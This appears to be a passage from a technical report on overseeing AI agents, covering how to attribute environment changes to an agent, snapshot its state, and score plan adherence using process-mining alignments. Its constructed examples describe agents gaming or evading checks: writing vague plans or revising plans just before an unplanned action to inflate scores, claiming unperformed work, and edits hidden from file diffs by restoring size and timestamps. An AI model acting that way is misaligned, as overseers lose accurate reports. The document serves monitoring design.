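The record changed in every condition in the table, so the figures do not show how much the change lowered success. Measuring that would require running the same tasks without a change, and the study has only a few control runs. When the change was unrelated and the current value was shown, agents succeeded in all three clinic controls and in all three controls for each insurance model. Each insurance model also passed its single control without any change.

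The study also can't show why displaying the value helped. The display may have drawn the agent's attention to a contradiction or saved it some of its limited number of actions. The results don't show how often records change during ordinary work. They also can't be used to rank the models, since each model attempted each task once per condition and the models received screenshots in different ways.

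#### What the agent's log would show

In nine of Sonnet's ten insurance runs without the display, and in all ten of Gemini's, the agent never reopened the policy page after the change. In a case like the one above, its log would contain a limit of 6,725 and an approval of 3,856.18, which are consistent. Only the portal's records would show that the limit had fallen before the approval.

Whether this counts as a departure depends on the plan. An agent that planned to "look up the limit, then approve the claim" has carried out both steps. If it planned instead to apply the limit in force at approval, it has departed from its plan, even though it made the same calls.

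A harness can prevent some of these mistakes. In Fan and colleagues' harness, an agent that has changed a file through the shell must reread it before using the edit tool on it. This rule does not help with records in outside services.

### Who made each change

Kadu and colleagues knew which change came from outside because they had made it themselves. In ordinary work, a diff between two moments mixes changes made by the agent's calls, its background processes and everyone else.

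Even with good logs, attribution can go wrong. In one of the researchers' tests, a simple checker assigned each change to the agent's nearest request in time, so it missed a change caused by a request the agent had not made. The full set of checks did better but was still unreliable. When an agent running another company's model produced 39 corrupted records, the checks caught 25, accepted 12 as clean and were inconclusive on 2. The researchers dispute some of the expected answers. Their abstract also reports that none of 26 corrupted records passed as clean in another test, but the researchers had created those records themselves from another model's specifications.

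In this constructed example, an agent working for an online shop plans to raise the price of product 42 and rebuild the catalogue page. Earlier in the run, it started a watcher and installed a Git hook in the shop's shared repository. An observer compares the state an hour later and finds ten changed records. The last four columns show whether each method would attribute the change to the agent.

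| Changed record | Cause | Isolated copy | Control run | Account | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of product 42 | The agent's update command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price history | A database rule that the update triggered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Catalogue page | The agent's build command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Style sheet | The agent's watcher, after the build | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
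| Watcher's log | The watcher, once a minute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Page header | The agent's hook, when a colleague committed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stock of product 51 | A colleague | No | Yes | No | No |
| Description of product 60 | A second agent using the same account | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expired shopping basket | An hourly clean-up job | No | No | No | No |
| Exchange rate | An hourly update job | No | No | No | No |

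The agent caused the first six changes, if we count those made by its watcher and hook. None of the methods identifies exactly those six.

#### Isolating the environment

If the agent works in its own copy of the files and database, every change in the copy comes from the agent or something it started. Agent-Diff relied on this for its table diffs, and YoloFS's staging layer has a similar purpose for files. In the example, isolating the agent gives five correct attributions and no false ones. The hook exists only in the copy, so the colleague never runs it and the page header does not change.

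But the copy must be merged back into the original. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that compares three versions of each file: the baseline B from which the agent started, the current original H, and the agent's copy S. The difference between B and S is the agent's work, and the difference between B and H is everyone else's. If the agent and someone else have made incompatible edits to the same lines, the system cancels the whole merge and reports the line numbers.

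Comparing three versions separates the edits but does not show whether they work together. *Claim Plane* (2026) notes that two agents using Git worktrees (separate working folders for one repository) can edit different files and still rely on incompatible assumptions. Isolation can even cause such mistakes. If the insurance agent had worked on a private copy of the portal, the diff would have been clean, but the copy would have kept the old limit no matter how often the agent checked it.

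Isolation may also be incomplete. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that worktrees share the repository's `.git` directory. A hook setting that one agent saves there can therefore affect another agent's commits. Methods that compare files can also miss changes. Reading all three versions of 1,000 files took Aegis OS 542 milliseconds, so it skips files whose size and modification time match the baseline. If an agent rewrites a file at the same length and restores the old modification time, the diff omits the edit. The original file is unaffected because the system doesn't copy the edit across, but an observer wouldn't know the edit had happened.

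#### Subtracting a control run

An observer could instead restore the starting state, let the environment run for an hour without the agent, and subtract the changes that occur anyway:

Δ_agent ≈ Δ_run \ Δ_control

Comparing with the control removes the expired basket and the exchange rate, because the hourly jobs run in both cases. It does not remove the work of the colleague or the second agent, because nobody can make them repeat the same hour. It also wrongly removes the watcher's log, because the agent started the watcher before the state was saved, so the watcher runs in the control too.

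Subtraction can hide a direct action too. If the agent deletes the expired basket itself before the hourly job does, the control run contains the same deletion, so subtraction removes it from the agent's diff. The exchange rate changes in both runs, but probably to different values. Comparing values would leave that change in the agent's diff, while comparing only which records changed would hide any tampering with the rate by the agent.

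One control run is rarely enough, because repeated runs can differ. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers repeated undisturbed agent runs five times on 20 tasks, with fixed random seeds. The sequences of steps were usually but not always identical, with an average difference of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no difference. An observer needs to measure this variation before attributing a small difference to the agent.

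#### Tagging by account or process

Databases can record which account made a change, and operating systems can record which process wrote a file. In the example, attributing changes by account correctly identifies five of the agent's changes but also includes the second agent's. Giving each run its own account would remove that error.

Process records alone are less useful here because the database server writes the prices for everyone. They show the server's process as the author whether the agent or a colleague sent the request. An observer would have to combine the user account recorded in the database's log with the process tree for local files.

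Neither tag attributes the page header correctly. The agent installed the hook, but the colleague's Git process ran it under the colleague's account. A tag identifies who carried out a change, but if the effect was deferred, a different person or agent may have caused it.

When agents don't have separate accounts, observers sometimes look for traces that agents leave in a repository. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) warns that this can produce false positives. For example, the coding agent Aider often uses a guidance file called `CONVENTIONS.md`, but many projects have a file of that name for human developers.

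### Saving the state between calls

More frequent snapshots make attribution easier because fewer changes fall between them. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can save an agent's environment after every tool call, so that an agent or user can return to an earlier state or try several continuations from it. The same snapshots could serve as evidence of effects, but the researchers did not test this use.

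To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish and holds back new ones. It then freezes the processes in the sandbox, saves their memory and the files, records the current position in the sequence of calls to remote services, and lets the processes continue.

| Part of the environment | What Planarian saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The sandbox's file system | Files outside the sandbox |
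| Processes | Memory and state of everything running in the sandbox | Processes outside the sandbox |
| Remote database | Position in the sequence of calls, with data for undoing the agent's changes | Changes by anyone else |

Saving the processes matters for deferred effects, because restoring only the file system would not bring back a running watcher. Planarian handles the remote database with a proxy instead of copying the data. The proxy sits between the agent and the database, and saves the old values of rows the agent changes or deletes and the keys of rows it adds. To restore an earlier state, the proxy undoes the agent's requests in reverse order. The prototype supports only SQL, the standard database language, and the proxy refuses requests it cannot make reversible. If a program in the sandbox contacts a service directly, the request bypasses the proxy.

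The proxy's data would also help with attribution. In the shop example, it would link the new price of product 42 to one request and leave out the colleague's stock change. It might miss the price history, because a database rule wrote that rather than the agent's own statement.

Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the part of the remote service that the agent can read or change. This assumption does not hold in the EnvOS tasks. If someone else edits a row after the agent does, restoring the agent's old value could erase that person's edit.

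#### How often, and at what cost

The researchers measured the overhead of snapshots by replaying recorded agent runs with and without them. In the system-administration and database tests, they took a snapshot after every call.

| Tasks | Added time, Planarian | Added time, full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
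| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian saves time by copying only the memory and files that have changed. It also does much of the work while the agent waits for the model's next reply. This work would delay the agent more with a faster model or a harness that sends several requests in a row.

Even a snapshot after every call leaves some changes mixed together. The difference between two consecutive snapshots covers both the wait for the model and the next call. A second snapshot just before each call would separate them. Let Bₖ be the state just before call k and Aₖ the state just after it:

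change during call k = diff(Bₖ, Aₖ)

change while waiting = diff(Aₖ, Bₖ₊₁)

In a closed sandbox, any change during the wait must come from a process that was already running, such as the watcher writing its log. The changes during the call can still include some made by the watcher.

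## Matching recorded effects to plan steps

An observer who knows which effects each call caused still has to decide which of those effects the plan provided for. Researchers in process mining, which compares records of business processes with models of how they should run, worked on a similar problem long before language-model agents existed.

### Alignments in process mining

In *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen use an example log of 1,391 reimbursement requests. An alignment pairs the events logged for one request with the steps of a model, and each pair is called a move. An event with no matching step is a move in the log only, and a step with no matching event is a move in the model only.

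In one logged case, staff examined a request thoroughly and paid it. One of the models provides only for a casual examination and a rejection:

| Log | Model | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Register request | Register request | Both |
| Examine thoroughly | – | Log only |
| – | Examine casually | Model only |
| Check ticket | Check ticket | Both |
| Decide | Decide | Both |
| Pay compensation | – | Log only |
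| – | Reject request | Model only |

If each unmatched move costs 1 and each matched move costs nothing, this alignment costs 4. An algorithm looks for the alignment with the lowest total cost. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) calls alignments the state of the art for checking a log against a model, and turns the cost into a fitness score for a single case:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched)

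The log and the model have five entries each, so the fitness is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) gives a simpler version, the number of matched moves divided by the total number of moves. That comes to 3/7, or about 0.43, for the same alignment.

The model completely fits only 455 of the 1,391 cases in the log, but the other cases still share most of their steps with it. Over the whole log, there are 2,884 unmatched moves, compared with 14,494 if nothing had matched, which gives a fitness of 0.8.

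For an agent, a log-only move is an action the plan lacks, and a model-only move is a planned step the agent skipped. A misplaced step counts as both. In an example from *Business Process Variant Analysis*, approval should follow payment but comes before it, so the alignment contains one unexpected approval and one missing one. Similarly, if an agent ran its tests after the commit instead of before, the alignment would contain an unexpected test run and a missing one. Reporting a single misplaced step would be clearer.

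#### Steps that leave no event

Some models contain steps that no log records. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls the corresponding moves silent, and *I Will Survive* (2022) gives them a cost of zero because nobody can observe them.

That is reasonable for a step that exists only to connect parts of a diagram, but risky for a step in an agent's plan. Suppose a plan includes the step "read the release notes". A kernel monitor could record the agent opening the file, but a file diff could not, so the step is silent only for some recorders. If the observer sets the step's cost to zero, an agent can skip it without penalty. Reporting the step as unobserved would be more accurate.

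#### From low-level events to activities

An alignment also requires the events and the steps to have comparable names. In *Event abstraction in process mining*, van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues (2020) review methods for logs more detailed than the model. In their example, a system records three events when an employee registers one request: `reg_act_start`, `opsi_pp_open` and `reg_act_end`. They write that conformance checking "is not properly applicable" without an exact match between events and activities.

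Effects have the same problem on a larger scale. Installing one software package can write hundreds of files, all covered by a single plan step, "update the dependency". Van Zelst and colleagues warn that the shortcut of keeping only the most frequent events usually produces models that describe the data badly. This would be especially harmful when overseeing agents, since a secret upload may happen only once.

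The order of effects within a group should usually not matter. A plan may require the tests to finish before the commit, but it rarely specifies which package file the installer should write first. Ten activities that can happen in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences, as van Zelst and colleagues point out.

### Required state changes and evidence of execution

Some evaluations of agents already compare state changes with an expected result. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSkiller*, generate simulated services, such as a hospital's booking system, and tasks for training agents to use them. Each task has a reference run. The evaluator compares the changes that the reference run made to the databases (Δ_gold) with the agent's changes (Δ_agent):

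Δ_gold ⊆ Δ_agent

The sign ⊆ means that every change in the first set must also be in the second. The evaluator compares the contents of records rather than their identifiers, because new records may receive random identifiers.

The condition also allows the agent to make changes that the reference run did not. Sun and colleagues intend this to permit valid auxiliary operations, but the formula does not test whether an extra change is valid. If the reference run cancels one appointment and the agent cancels all of them, the condition still holds.

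Other checks might catch that. One compares the agent's calls with those of the reference run and allows extra calls only if they do not harm the state. Another uses a language model to look for problems such as invented facts and policy breaches. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the final score is their product, so an agent has to pass all of them.

Pysklo and colleagues' closed-world rule for database changes is stricter, because it rejects any change that the task's author did not provide for. Let R be the required effects, P the permitted ones and E the observed ones. Requiring everything in R and allowing nothing outside R and P gives:

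R ⊆ E ⊆ R ∪ P

The left half corresponds to Sun and colleagues' rule, and the right half excludes unplanned effects. But their rule uses a reference run rather than the agent's own plan, so an agent that follows a different but sensible plan can fail it. A plan that nobody has carried out before has no reference changes.

Judges that score plan adherence start from the plan. Oota and colleagues use a rule-based verifier and a language model judge, which scores from 0 to 3 how much of the declared plan an agent completed. The judge's instructions require concrete actions or observations as evidence for a step. They forbid counting a step as done merely because the agent mentioned it in its reasoning or because the task succeeded.

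Jia and colleagues used an automated method to improve their judge's instructions. Under the revised instructions, the judge checks that the agent called each planned tool, that the tool returned output, and that the agent used that output. The instructions also include a warning about code that prepares and prints an assignment for another agent but never sends it.

These instructions help a judge catch agents that claim work they did not do. But if a command returns a success status without having its intended effect, the record can still meet all three of Jia and colleagues' conditions.

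### A procedure that uses calls and effects

The following procedure is a construction that combines these ideas. It is not a published measure, and nobody has validated it.

1. Before the run, someone lists the required and permitted effects of each plan step.
2. During the run, a recorder collects effects. The observer notes which channels it covers, such as files, processes, network connections and remote services.
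3. The observer removes routine noise, such as the libraries that every program loads. Caper's effects reports do something similar.
4. The observer attributes each remaining effect to a call or to another cause, using methods such as isolation and process records.
5. The observer matches each call to a plan step and compares the call's effects with that step's list.
6. The result lists the missing effects, the unplanned effects and the channels that the recorder did not cover.

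Two figures can accompany these lists, with vertical bars for the number of items in a set:

coverage = |R ∩ E| / |R|

unplanned share = |E \ (R ∪ P)| / |E|

A permission should apply only to the step that needs it. For example, the installer may write package files while the agent updates a dependency, but a change to those files during the commit would be unplanned.

### Updating a dependency

In this constructed example, an agent working on a JavaScript project plans to update a dependency (a package the project uses), run the tests and commit the result. The call log contains all three commands, and each returned a success status.

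| Plan step | Call | Required effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the dependency | `npm install parser@5` | Changed manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies | Yes |
| Run the tests | `npm test` | Completed test process | No |
| Commit | `git commit -am "Update parser"` | New commit | Yes |

The tests never started. `npm test` runs a project script that exits with a success status if no test database is configured. The agent took this status to mean that the tests had passed.

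Call-level alignment finds all three steps in the right order, and the PC score is 1. Coverage of the required effects is 2/3.

The recorder also observed other effects, all during the first call:

| Effect | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lock file, which lists exact package versions | 1 | Permitted |
| New or changed package files | 1,200 | Permitted |
| New repository hook that runs before each push | 1 | Unplanned |
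| Connection to an unfamiliar server | 1 | Unplanned |

The packages came from a local cache, so the installation did not need a connection. An installation script inside the new package added the hook and contacted the server.

#### Which effects to count

Including the changed manifest and the new commit, there are 1,205 effects, of which two (0.17%) are unplanned. If the observer counts the package files as one effect, two of six (33%) are unplanned.

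Both figures describe the same run. If the package had 12,000 files, the first would fall below 0.02%, although the hook and the connection would be just as serious. The figure of 1,205 isn't a raw count, because the example counts the several files Git writes for a commit as one effect.

Grouping the package files makes the unplanned effects easier to see, but the resulting share of one third is no better as a measure of risk. If the package had also changed three harmless settings files with the user's permission, the share would have fallen to 2/9 with no change in risk. The observer should therefore report the number of unplanned effects and describe each one.

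#### How serious each effect is

Neither share would change if the unplanned effects were a temporary file and a leftover log. Similarly, coverage would still be 2/3 if the tests had passed and the agent had forgotten to commit, which the user could fix in seconds.

In process mining, costs can reflect such differences. For example, van der Aalst and colleagues suggest a higher cost for skipping a payment than for skipping a minor check. They also allow partial matches between similar steps. If confusing the two kinds of examination cost 0.8, the best alignment in the reimbursement case would cost 2.8 instead of 4.

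An observer of the dependency update might assign 5 points to the missing tests, 5 to the hook and 10 to the connection. The total is 20, regardless of the number of package files. If the unplanned effects were instead two leftover files at 1 point each, the total would be 7.

These numbers are arbitrary, however. Alizadeh, de Leoni and Zannone note in *History-based Construction of Log-Process Alignments for Conformance Checking* that people often set such costs by judgement, which is prone to error. The costs also determine which alignment the algorithm chooses, so a badly chosen cost can change the diagnosis as well as the total. A sensible cost for the connection would depend on what the script sent, which the recorder may not have captured.

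#### Other rules applied to the same run

Sun and colleagues' state rule would probably accept this run. Passing tests usually leave no change in the project, so a reference run would differ from the agent's run only in ways the rule permits. Their check of calls would also find the test command. The language model might still detect the problem if the output showed that the script had skipped the tests.

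A closed-world rule for files would reject the run because of the hook, but it would miss the connection and the absent test process.

If the recorder tracked only files, the observer would not know whether the tests had run. Coverage would lie between 2/3 and 1, and the number of unplanned effects would be at least one. Counting the tests as missing would be unfair to the agent, while leaving them out would give a misleading coverage of 2/2.

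### What the calls add

Someone who saw only the effects would know that no test process had finished, but not whether the agent had tried to run one. Combining the two records separates these cases:

| | Required effect observed | Required effect missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching call logged | The agent probably carried out the step | The attempt failed, or the command did something else |
| No matching call logged | Another call, a subagent or someone else caused the effect | The agent probably skipped the step |

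The dependency update has two steps in the top-left cell and the test step in the top-right one. An agent that had never issued `npm test` would also have coverage of 2/3, but it would have disregarded its plan, whereas this agent needs a test command that reports skipped tests.

Failed attempts can also matter even when they change nothing. Suppose an agent tries to upload the source code to a public site and the site rejects its password. The site has no new files, so a record of state changes would contain nothing unplanned. But the call log would contain the upload command, and a network monitor might record the connection.

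Calls also provide evidence of intent, which the hook alone cannot provide because it would be identical if the agent had written it deliberately. In the example, the log records only a request for an installation, which suggests that the agent did not know about the hook. That matters when deciding whether to replace the package or stop using the agent.

### Deciding which effects to permit

Plans rarely list effects. For example, "Update the dependency" doesn't mention the lock file or the package folder, so someone has to list each step's expected effects before the run. For routine steps, developers could write this list once and reuse it across projects. Less routine steps would take more work, and people might disagree about them, as Oota and colleagues' annotators often did about free-text plans.

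Some steps have no obvious effect. An agent can "consider whether the new version is compatible" without changing or opening anything. Oota and colleagues' verifier leaves such steps out, and excludes runs in which it cannot score any step. An effect-based measure could do the same, but its results should include the number of steps left out. Otherwise, an agent could raise its coverage by writing vague plans.

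Another way to obtain the list is to carry out the plan in a disposable copy and record what changes, much as Sun and colleagues do with their reference runs. In the example, though, the package would install its hook in the copy too, so someone who accepted every effect of the trial would add the hook to the permitted list. Recording many earlier runs has a related weakness. Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that event logs don't contain what could not happen. If none of 50 earlier installations added a hook, hooks might be forbidden or only rare.

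#### Lists that permit too much

Without a list of permitted effects, the measure would penalise almost every run for incidental effects, such as a lock file, that are not departures from the plan. But a broad list can hide real departures. If the list for the dependency update allowed any change inside the project folder, it would also allow the hook, because Git stores hooks in that folder by default.

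One process model that van der Aalst and colleagues discuss has the same fault. It allows almost any sequence of steps between registration and the final decision to pay or reject. All 1,391 cases fit it, so its fitness is 1, but it would also allow a case in which staff decided five times without examining the request. To detect such models, the researchers calculate precision. At each point in the log, they divide the number of different steps recorded in that situation by the number the model allows, then average the results. The permissive model scores 0.41, compared with 0.97 for a model that describes the process well.

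Precision is harder to calculate for a single agent run, because the run may need only a few of its permissions. With records of many runs, an observer could look for permissions that no run has used and consider removing them.

Even a narrow permission can cover something harmful. All 1,200 package files are in the expected folder, but one of them could contain malicious code. Grouping them is fine for counting, but it doesn't justify skipping a check of their contents.

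#### Lists written after the run

A judge who has already seen the effects can make almost any run look faithful by adding those effects to the permitted list. Similarly, another of van der Aalst and colleagues' models just lists all 21 sequences in the log, and its fitness and precision are both 1.

They detect that problem by estimating how likely a new case is to contain something the model has not seen. The resulting generalisation score for this model is 0.99, because most cases in the log follow a few common sequences. If each sequence occurred only once, the score would fall to 0.12. A judge who writes a list from one agent run has even less evidence than such a log would provide.

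Fixing the list of permitted effects before the run avoids this. Oota and colleagues use a separate judge for plan quality, which receives the user's goal, the available tools and the plan, but nothing about the execution. A person or model drafting the list could work under the same restriction.

No list will include every reasonable effect, so a reviewer needs a way to accept some unlisted effects later. If the new package were a tool for managing hooks, the reviewer might well accept the hook it installed. The result should then record two unforeseen effects and note which one the reviewer accepted and why. Removing the hook from the count would hide that the original list had not included it.

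Changes of plan give the agent a similar opportunity. Oota and colleagues instruct their adherence judge to score an agent against its revised plan if the agent explicitly revised it. This is fair for measuring whether the agent does what it says it will do. But an agent could add "install a repository hook" to its plan just before installing one. Someone who approved the earlier plan would want the hook to count as unplanned unless they had also approved the revision. The observer should therefore keep every version of the plan with the time it took effect, and compare the effects with both the last version the user approved and the agent's latest version.
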